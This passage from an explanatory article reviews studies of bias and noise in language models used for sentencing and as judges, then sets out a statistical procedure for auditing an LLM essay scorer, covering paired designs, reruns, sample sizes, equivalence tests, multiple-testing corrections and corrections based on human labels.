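Here $p_l$ is that share for label $l$, and the weight $w_l$ is the number of usable cases for that label. At a temperature of 0, average inconsistency across 15 models was between 15% and 18% (the paper gives both figures), and it rose at higher temperatures. The measure does not subtract rerun noise, and it treats a change of one month like a change of ten years.

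Bias, the second measure, requires a consistent direction. For each label, a regression estimates

$$\ln(\text{months}_{iv} + 1) = \gamma_i + \alpha_v + \varepsilon_{iv},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a separate baseline for document $i$ and $\alpha_v$ is the effect of value $v$, such as "female", compared with a reference value. Because each document has its own baseline, the regression compares a case only with altered copies of itself, and the seriousness of the crime cancels out. An $\alpha_v$ of 0.1 means that sentences are about 10% longer.

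The third measure is unequal error, which the researchers call imbalanced inaccuracy. It uses the same regression, but the outcome is the absolute difference in months between the model's sentence and the real court's. For example, if the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 and women 200, the model is biased, but its error is 50 months for both groups.

With this many labels, some will look significant by luck. Hu and colleagues tested 96 label values for each model, so at the 5% level about five should come out significant even if no label has any effect. They therefore counted the significant results, $k$, and calculated how often chance alone would produce at least that many out of $N$ tests at threshold $\tau$:

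$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j} \tau^j (1-\tau)^{N-j}.$$

By chance alone, 96 tests at the 5% level would produce ten or more significant results only about 2% of the time. At temperature 0, the number of significant biases was higher than chance would explain in 14 of 15 models, and errors were significantly unequal in 14 of 15.

The formula assumes that the 96 tests are independent, but they are not fully independent, because several values of one label share a reference group and different labels draw on overlapping documents. False positives will therefore tend to occur together. This makes the true probabilities higher than the calculated ones, though probably not by enough to overturn a result that holds for nearly every model. Because the test covers the whole set of labels, it can show that a model has some biases but not which of the significant labels are false positives.

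Women generally received shorter sentences where sex had an effect, and rural household registration usually lengthened sentences where it had one. Earlier research had found both patterns in real courts. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models and the victim's age in only one. Two of the most biased labels, the level of the court and the compulsory measure (a restriction such as detention before trial), are also among the hardest to call irrelevant. Higher courts hear more serious cases, as Hu and colleagues note, so the label "Intermediate People's Court" is some evidence that the crime was grave. A fair judge should still sentence on the facts, but being influenced by the court's level is a different failing from punishing someone for being poor.

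The models were also poor at the task. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many of them must have been far too long. This affects the third measure, because when a model is already too harsh, any label that lengthens its sentence also increases its error. Bias and unequal error will therefore largely coincide, and the researchers found a positive correlation between them.

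They also found that less consistent models had fewer biases and that more accurate models had more. The first result may be an artefact of counting significant labels. Random variation in sentences widens the margin of error around each $\alpha_v$, so a less consistent model can have the same biases as a more consistent one but fewer that reach significance. The second result could have the same cause if the more accurate models were also more consistent. It would be fairer to rank models by the size of the effects than by their number.

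### Victims and prestige

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on short invented cases, averaging ten valid runs for each version. One case tested for the tendency to see victims as morally better people. In it, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken than when it was returned. The difference in a study of people was 0.5 points.

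Other cases varied prestige. Four of the models gave usable answers about an embezzler who was either a doctor or a receptionist. Depending on the model, the doctor's sentence was between about three months shorter and 13 months longer than the receptionist's. In the human benchmark, it was eight months longer. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale changed the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 points for people. The models' damages for discrimination were 1.6 to 3.1 times as high at a prestigious company as at an ordinary one, compared with 3 times as high in the human benchmark.

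The last result depends on very few runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ratio, with awards averaging $74.5 million against the prestigious company and $24.3 million against the ordinary one, but a single award of $325 million accounts for much of the gap. That award must have been against the prestigious company, because all ten awards against the ordinary one total only $243 million. The other nine awards against the prestigious company average $46.7 million, which would lower the ratio to 1.9. Prestige may also be legally relevant here, since employees of a leading firm may lose higher salaries.

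Liu also reports that no model rated a sexual assault victim lower for having at first consented to intimacy, though people tend to do so. Only two models rated both this victim and one who had never consented. Both models gave each victim a 9, the maximum, so they had no room to rate one above the other.

### Why some studies find an effect and others do not

The models Posner and Saran tested mostly ignored irrelevant facts, while those in the other three studies reacted to them. Differences in capability explain some of this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are much stronger than most of the models that sentenced the Chinese defendants, and evidence order affected GPT-5.2 less than GPT-4o. But capability can't explain all of it. Llama 4 Scout reacted to sympathy in the war crimes appeal but not in the car accident cases, even though it got half of the accident cases wrong. Hu and colleagues also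 found no tendency for newer or larger models to be less biased.

The form of the answer probably matters more. Posner and Saran asked for one of two verdicts on a legal question, while the other studies asked for a number, such as months in prison or a probability of guilt. Suppose a model's leaning towards affirming varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and the model affirms whenever the leaning is above zero. Suppose also that a likeable defendant lowers the leaning by 0.3. In a clear case, where the leaning averages 2.5, the rate of affirming falls from 99.4% to 98.6%, a change that 25 runs would almost never reveal. In a close case, where the leaning averages zero, the rate falls from 50% to 38%. If the model gave its leaning as a number, the shift of 0.3 would be equally easy to detect in both cases.

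GPT-5's perfect record therefore shows that likeability did not decide this dispute, which is what matters to the parties, but likeability could still influence the model. For example, it might award less to an unlikeable plaintiff if asked to assess her damages.

The questions also differ in how much legal guidance the models had. In Posner and Saran's experiments, they could use lawyers' briefs and a precedent to decide what to consider. No statute fixes how many months a particular theft deserves or how moral a student with a broken iPad is, so a model has to draw on general associations, which can include stereotypes about wealth or victims. Finally, a search through 65 labels is far more likely to find an effect than a test of one. The same model can ignore sympathy in one study and still show bias in another.

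### Models as evidence of what words mean

Some judges have consulted language models on a narrower question, the ordinary meaning of a word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), an American appeal court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom disclosed in a separate opinion that he had asked an AI model and found its answer helpful, though the answer did not decide the case. Kieffaber (2025), writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, compares the opinion to the Deep Blue computer's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

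Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to this practice. Its supporters hope that a model trained on vast amounts of text can provide objective evidence of how people use a word, leaving less to the judge's preferences. Pruss and Allen reply that inferring ordinary meaning itself requires discretionary decisions. They also argue that applying a legal term is always partly normative, and that crowdsourcing the law's meaning has no democratic legitimacy. In their view, a model that captured ordinary usage perfectly would only make this last problem more obvious.

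The best answer to the first point is that judges already make such choices when they pick a dictionary, and a model's answer is easier to check. Anyone can rerun the question, reword it or ask another model. These checks may show that the method is unreliable. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran cite tests in which some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of a set of legal questions, even at temperature 0. But others can discover this instability if the judge publishes the prompt, which they couldn't do if the judge relied on private intuition.

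The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, and the reply works better for contracts than for statutes. When an insurance policy has to mean what an ordinary customer would take it to mean, usage is already the legal test, and a model can give the judge some evidence of it, provided that its answers track how people speak. When a statute uses a word like "cruel" or "reasonable", even a perfectly stable answer from a model would only be evidence of common usage, which doesn't settle what the law should forbid.

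## How to design an audit that separates noise, bias and confounding

The seven cases differ in how much the researchers controlled, and so in what their results can rule out.

| Case | Who set the factor | Was the content held fixed? | Were verdicts repeated? | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole rulings | A routine that the parties dispute | No | No | Weaker cases came later, or judges put off long ones |
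| Noise audits of human judges | Researchers, who gave every judge the same cases | Yes | Rarely | Careless answers, or honest differences in values |
| Noise audits of models, such as Yagubyan's | Researchers, who chose the models and prompts | Yes | Up to 50 times | The order of the answers, where it varied between runs |
| Order swaps, such as those by Zarei and colleagues | Researchers, who used both orders | Yes | On 50 of 200 articles | Chance, for pairs judged once in each order |
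| Earlier verdicts, in Temkit's test | The researcher | Yes, for the item under test | Ten times | The earlier items themselves, not the verdicts on them |
| Length and authorship | Researchers, usually with a rewriting model | Only roughly | In some studies | Real differences in quality or style |
| Altered court cases, such as the appeal used by Posner and Saran | Researchers | Yes, apart from the precedent and the defendant | 25 times | Several traits of the defendant changed together |

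All seven compare verdicts that should agree, at least on average, so none requires a list of correct verdicts. They differ most in how the comparison came about. Danziger and his colleagues did not set the order of the parole cases, so they had to argue that nothing relevant changed along with it. Researchers arranged the other six comparisons, and most of the remaining doubts are about whether their change also altered something else. Swapping two answers keeps their wording the same, but lengthening an answer does not, and replacing one defendant with another changes his nationality as well as his remorse.

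Random assignment controls for confounding, comparing versions reveals bias, and reruns measure noise. If an audit leaves out one of these, the results of the other two will be hard to interpret.

### A procedure and the reason for each step

Suppose an exam board uses an LLM judge to score essays from 1 to 10. Each essay has a cover line naming the pupil's school, and the board wants to know whether the judge scores the same essay higher when that line names a famous fee-paying school instead of an ordinary state school.

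1. Write down why the factor is irrelevant. Here the score is supposed to describe the essay, and the school's name is no part of it. The auditor also records the largest shift that the board would tolerate and lists every factor to be tested, because these choices are easy to bend once the results are in.
2. Randomise the order. In pairwise judging this includes the order of the answers. In the essay audit it means shuffling the requests, so that the two versions of an essay run at random times. If every state-school version ran on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, a model update overnight would be a confounder.
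3. Use a fresh conversation for every request. Otherwise earlier essays and scores can affect the next score, and the judge may even have the other version of the same essay in front of it.
4. Run each version more than once. Reruns show how far scores move when nothing has changed, and without that figure the auditor can't interpret a change on a single essay.
5. Check that the edit preserved quality. If it made the essay worse, a lower score is correct.
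6. Include a relevant change, such as deleting the paragraph with the essay's main evidence, to show that the judge responds to quality at all. The altered precedent did this job in the war crimes appeal.
7. Log the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and every raw reply, including the unreadable ones. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a difference came from the factor, the model or the program that read the replies.
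8. Analyse by item. For each essay, subtract the average score under one cover line from the average under the other, and treat that difference as one observation. The essays are separate pieces of evidence, but ten runs of the same essay are not.

The fifth step is easy for a cover line, which leaves the essay unchanged. Four of the seven cues that Xu and colleagues tested were of this kind. Rewritten answers need to be checked. *BiasScope* (2026), a method that searches for biases automatically, had a strong model judge samples of the altered pairs, and it got about 99% of them right. This shows that the better answer stayed better, but the gap between the two may have narrowed, and the paper acknowledges that added length could explain part of an effect. Rewriting every text twice, as in *RATE* (2024), removes more of the side effects. *RATE* found that reward models' apparent preference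 for length may be "mainly an artifact" of naive comparisons. The method is also inexpensive, at about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

Any change to a prompt, whatever it means, can shift a score slightly. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examines how typos and altered punctuation, which don't change a text's content, can distort measurements of bias. The exam board's auditor can guard against this with a placebo, such as a different candidate number on the cover line. If changing the number shifts individual scores as much as changing the school's name does, the name probably isn't causing the shifts.

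Temkit's experiment shows why the log matters. He requested some models by alias, and a provider can later point an alias to an updated model without notice. Two Anthropic models had no dated version available, so nobody can be sure of repeating those runs on the same model. A crash also left 2,186 duplicate rows for one model, Qwen3 30B. Without the raw records, he could not have reported that this model showed no significant effect when he kept the first copy of each row, but did when he kept the last copy or a random one.

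The auditor should count unreadable replies in a way that can't favor their own hypothesis. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* had 35 such replies, all from one judge, and counted them as "none", which could not inflate the bias under study. When a larger share of replies is unreadable, as in Temkit's data, the auditor has to report how much the missing verdicts could change the result. Yang and colleagues recommend also recording tie-breaking and abstentions.

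### How many items an audit needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for two versions of the same essays:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of essays, $\delta$ is the smallest average shift that the auditor wants to detect, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the cover line's true effect across essays. The variance of a single score across reruns is $\sigma_A^2$ for one version and $\sigma_B^2$ for the other, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of size $\delta$, $z_\beta$ is 0.84, so the two add up to 2.8.

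Suppose a pilot gives $\omega^2 = 0.04$ and rerun noise of 0.125 for each version, and the auditor plans five runs of each. The variance of an essay's measured shift is then $0.04 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.09$, so its standard deviation is 0.30. With 200 essays, the smallest shift that the audit can reliably detect is

$$\delta = \frac{2.8 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.059,$$

or about 0.06 points. Detecting 0.05 points takes $2.8^2 \times 0.09 / 0.05^2$, or about 282 essays. Because $\delta$ is squared, halving the shift quadruples the number of essays.

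These numbers are small only because each essay is compared with itself. If the auditor gave one cover line to 200 essays and the other to 200 different essays, differences in quality would obscure the effect. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between essays, the variance of the comparison would be $2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$ instead of 0.09, and the smallest detectable shift would be 0.42 points. Matching the precision of the paired design would take 50 times as many essays.

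### Why more reruns cannot replace more items

Extra runs shrink only the terms in the formula that contain $K$. The term for $\omega^2$, the variation in the effect between essays, shrinks only when the auditor adds essays.

| Essays | Runs per version | Requests | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.059 |
| 500 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.050 |
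| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 0.040 |

Doubling the number of essays and running each version five times detects shifts almost as small as running each version of the original essays a thousand times, with a hundredth of the requests. For a fixed number of requests, running each version once on as many essays as possible gives the best estimate of the average shift. But one run per version can't separate $\omega^2$ from rerun noise, so at least some essays need repeats. New essays may also cost more than new runs, especially if people have to check each edit.

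Reruns do more harm if the auditor counts them as independent. Suppose the auditor runs each version 50 times, pairs up the runs and treats the result as 10,000 separate differences. The correlation between two differences from the same essay is

$$\rho = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.29} \approx 0.138.$$

The design effect is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an average. With $m$ observations in each cluster, it equals $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which here is $1 + 49 \times 0.138$, or about 7.8. The 10,000 differences therefore give only as much precision as about 1,290 independent ones. Even with unlimited reruns, the 200 essays could not give more precision than $200/0.138$, or about 1,450, independent differences. An auditor who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error 2.8 times too small, and a cover line with no average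 effect would look significant about 48% of the time. For the same reason, Temkit's 8,387 scores were equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones.

Essays can form clusters too, for example when several come from one pupil or answer one exam question. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites statistical work that bases the choice of clusters on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatment. It also warns that the usual corrections work poorly with fewer than about 50 clusters. When a study ranks 11 to 20 models and treats each as a cluster, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Researchers who audit a handful of judges can therefore learn a good deal about those judges but very little about LLM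 judges in general.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of reruns, because this can turn noise that reruns would remove into variation that they can't remove. Suppose a judge answers yes or no, and its probability of "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance between items is 1/12 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. An auditor should use the same temperature as the organisation. If the judge's verdict is a single token and the software provides token probabilities, the auditor can also use the probability of "yes" directly, which removes the sampling noise without reruns.

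### What a non-significant result means

Suppose the audit with 200 essays finds that the famous school's name raises scores by 0.02 points on average. The standard error is $0.30/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.021, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06. The shift is not significant, but the board can't conclude that names have no influence, because the data are also compatible with an effect of 0.06. A smaller audit would have had a wider interval, compatible with far larger effects.

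In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the shift is too large to tolerate. The auditor first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest tolerable shift, and then usually runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the shift is $\Delta$ or more and one against the possibility that it is $-\Delta$ or less. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the shift lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. In the example, that interval runs from −0.015 to 0.055, so the judge passes with a margin of 0.10 but not with a margin of 0.05.

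The margin determines the outcome, so it has to be based on something other than the data. The exam board can base it on how many pupils it will allow to pass or fail because of a cover line. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 and the pass mark is at the average, a shift of 0.05 changes the result for about 13 pupils in every 1,000, and a shift of 0.10 for about 27.

Published margins have weaker justifications. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human annotators typically differ by more than that. This would be a poor argument in an audit for bias, because disagreement between annotators averages out over many texts, while a bias of 3 points doesn't. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups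 of models were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. Reporting several margins is good practice, but a shift can be much smaller than those gaps and still be too large to accept.

Auditors can calculate afterwards the smallest equivalence margin that the data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results exclusion bounds, not demonstrations of equivalence. One of its tests, with 20 items, ruled out only effects of at least 0.26 standard deviations. Another bound was 0.43, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

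An equivalence test also needs more data than many auditors expect. If the cover line has no average effect, 200 essays give only about a 52% chance of passing the test with a margin of 0.05, and an 80% chance requires about 308. Passing the test does not show that individual scores are unaffected. With $\omega^2 = 0.04$, the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across essays, so even if the average effect is zero, about a third of essays gain or lose more than 0.2 points when the school changes. The auditor should report $\omega$ next to the average, because individual pupils' gains and losses cancel out in the average.

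### Testing many factors

If the board also tests names, handwriting notes, dates and other details, some may look influential by chance. With 12 independent tests of factors that have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Corrections for multiple testing differ in strictness. Suppose the five smallest of the 12 $p$-values are 0.001, 0.0044, 0.010, 0.014 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1.

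| Method | Threshold | Factors found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 for each | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.05/12 for each | 1 |
| Holm | 0.05/12 for the smallest, 0.05/11 for the next and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | $k \times 0.05/12$ for the $k$th smallest, keeping everything up to the last success | 4 |

The Bonferroni and Holm methods limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Holm's method is never less powerful, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, which suits a first screening whose findings will be retested. An auditor who plans to claim that a judge discriminates against a particular group should use Bonferroni or Holm.

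The correction for multiple tests has to cover every test the auditor ran, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all pairwise comparisons, not just the ones a user might want to report. Stricter thresholds require more data. With the Bonferroni threshold for 12 factors, detecting a shift of 0.05 points takes about 495 essays instead of 282. The auditor can claim that all 12 factors are harmless without a correction, because that claim requires all 12 equivalence tests to succeed.

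Statistical corrections cannot make up for missing reruns. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents a method for auditing software that screens job applicants. The method uses counterfactual pairs and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but the published numbers come from a single run. The paper warns that borderline findings may be unstable and that the method needs repeated trials before anyone relies on it for legal purposes.

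Another mistake is to report only how a judge responds to factors that should not matter. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 biases and also reports each judge's accuracy on the unaltered items, so readers can tell a judge that is steady because it judges well from one that hardly responds to anything.

### What human labels add

Comparing a judge's scores for two versions of an essay, each with a different school on the cover line, doesn't show which score is correct. If examiners mark the essays without the cover line, the auditor can see whether the judge gives one school a bonus or the other a penalty. Examiners' marks on a small random sample can also be used to correct the judge's average score over a much larger set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this.

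Misclassification correction starts from the judge's error rates. Suppose examiners would pass a share $\theta$ of all essays. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the essays that they would pass, and fails a share $q_0$ of those that they would fail. Its own pass rate is then $p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeded the examiners on the labelled sample:

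$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat Y_j - Y_j),$$

where $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict on labelled essay $j$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $Y_j$ is the examiner's and $m$ is the number of labels.

If $\theta = 0.5$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the judge passes 55% of essays, and both methods correct this to 50%. If sampling error in the labelled set makes the estimate of $q_0$ 0.65 instead, misclassification correction gives $0.20/0.45$, or 44.4%, while prediction-powered inference gives 47.5%. Misclassification correction magnifies the error because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, and the magnification grows as the judge approaches random guessing, where the denominator is zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging as an assumption of the method.

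Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than misclassification correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version reduces the variance further by giving the judge less weight when its judgments correlate weakly with people's. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, misclassification correction produced confidence intervals about ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

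They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. In some cases, the uncorrected 90% intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, against 0.76 to 0.96 for misclassification correction. But the judges seem to have added nothing, because by the textbook formula the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Better judges help, though less than one might hope. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and people have labelled 200 of 2,000 essays, half of them as passes, the tuned method's variance formula implies that using the judge gives the same precision as about 296 human labels alone.

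When labels are old, misclassification correction has an advantage over subtracting last year's difference because it still works if $\theta$ has changed, as long as the judge's error rates haven't. Suppose next year's pupils are better, so $\theta$ rises to 0.8, and the judge passes 70% of essays. Subtracting last year's difference of 5 points gives 65%, which is 15 points too low, while misclassification correction gives $0.40/0.50$, or 80%. If the error rates have changed too, neither method is reliable without new labels.

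### Items with more than one acceptable rating

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when more than one rating is reasonable. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or as harmless still has to pick one if the form offers only "yes" and "no". If such raters tend to pick "no" and a judge tends to pick "yes", the judge will appear to make many errors even though the raters would have accepted its answers.

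Their remedy is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. They prove that, without one of these changes, nobody can recover the acceptable answers from the forced choices alone, even if raters never make mistakes. In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

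Guerdan and colleagues also report that the usual validation method can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best available one. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters had to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". At an assumed rate of 30%, the usual method, which measures agreement with the majority label, favoured Claude. But Claude made the same decision as people on whether to allow a comment 55% of the time, against 84% for Mistral. At rates of 20% or less, the usual method chose the best judge. Mistral's agreement with people on these decisions rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed rate went from zero to 40%. The choice of judge can therefore depend on something the ratings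 don't record, and the 34% figure depends on a guess about it.

An irrelevant influence is a problem even when every score it produces is acceptable. An essay could reasonably get a 6 or a 7, but if the judge gives it a 7 with one school on the cover line and a 6 with the other, the school's name determines which score the pupil gets.

### Making the input worse on purpose

The essay audit uses only one size of relevant change. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose a graded version in *Noise-Response Calibration*, which checks that a judge performs worse as its input deteriorates.

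1. Measure the judge's performance on clean inputs with known answers.
2. Corrupt the inputs at several levels of severity. For tables of data, they add random amounts to the numbers. For text, they drop words, swap letters and insert typos.
3. Repeat the test five times at each level.
4. Fit a straight line, $\mathcal{P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \varepsilon$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is performance and $n_k$ is the severity of the noise. Trust the judge on this task only if the slope $\beta_1$ is significantly below zero.

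GPT-5-mini got significantly worse on all four text datasets, where it classified the sentiment of reviews and financial news. On tables, it got significantly worse in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks where it had to predict a number. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may rely on shortcuts or memorised associations in the other tasks.

Some tasks may appear insensitive to noise for more ordinary reasons. The paper labels a task "insensitive" when the slope is not significant, but showing that noise has little effect requires an equivalence test. The noise affected only numerical columns, and each prompt showed at most ten columns, so in some tasks it may have missed the useful information. A model that is already guessing also can't get much worse, and the insensitive tasks tended to have lower accuracy on clean data. Whichever explanation is right, low accuracy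 is a good reason not to use the model for that task, but the test on clean data would have revealed it without the noise test.

The expected response also depends on what the noise destroys. Typos should not lower an essay's score if the rubric ignores spelling. The exam board would do better to delete one supporting paragraph at a time and check that the average score falls at each step. It can do this without knowing the right scores, because it knows which way they should move. A judge could pass this check and still favour a famous school, so the board also needs the cover-line test.

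### When noise matters

Noise that can decide a single verdict can be harmless when many verdicts are averaged. Mishler tested this in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, written for TensorZero, a company that makes software for building AI applications. For each of five tasks, automated evaluators scored 50 attempts by each of 25 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. On the word game Wordle, the correlation between the evaluator's score and the true result was 0.41 for single attempts by the same agent and 0.96 for the agents' averages. The evaluator picked the better of two agents 87% of the time. On two other tasks it did so only 64% of the time, which may mean that 50 attempts were too few or that the evaluator was rewarding the wrong things. More attempts would help only in the first case because, as Mishler points out,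 a strong enough bias towards a worse agent will put it ahead however much data there is.

In the essay audit, a single score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.125}$, or about 0.35 points, across reruns. For the average score of a school with 200 pupils, the standard deviation falls to 0.025 points. A bias of 0.05 points would be twice that, so the board should worry mainly about bias when it compares schools.

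For a single pupil, by contrast, noise matters much more than the cover line's 0.05 points. Suppose an essay would average 6.1 over many runs and the pass mark is 6. If scores follow a bell curve, the pupil will fail on 39% of single runs. Averaging five runs reduces this to 26%, and getting below 5% takes about 34 runs. A board that uses the judge for individual results therefore needs a rule for scores near the pass mark, such as sending them to an examiner, even if the audit finds no bias.
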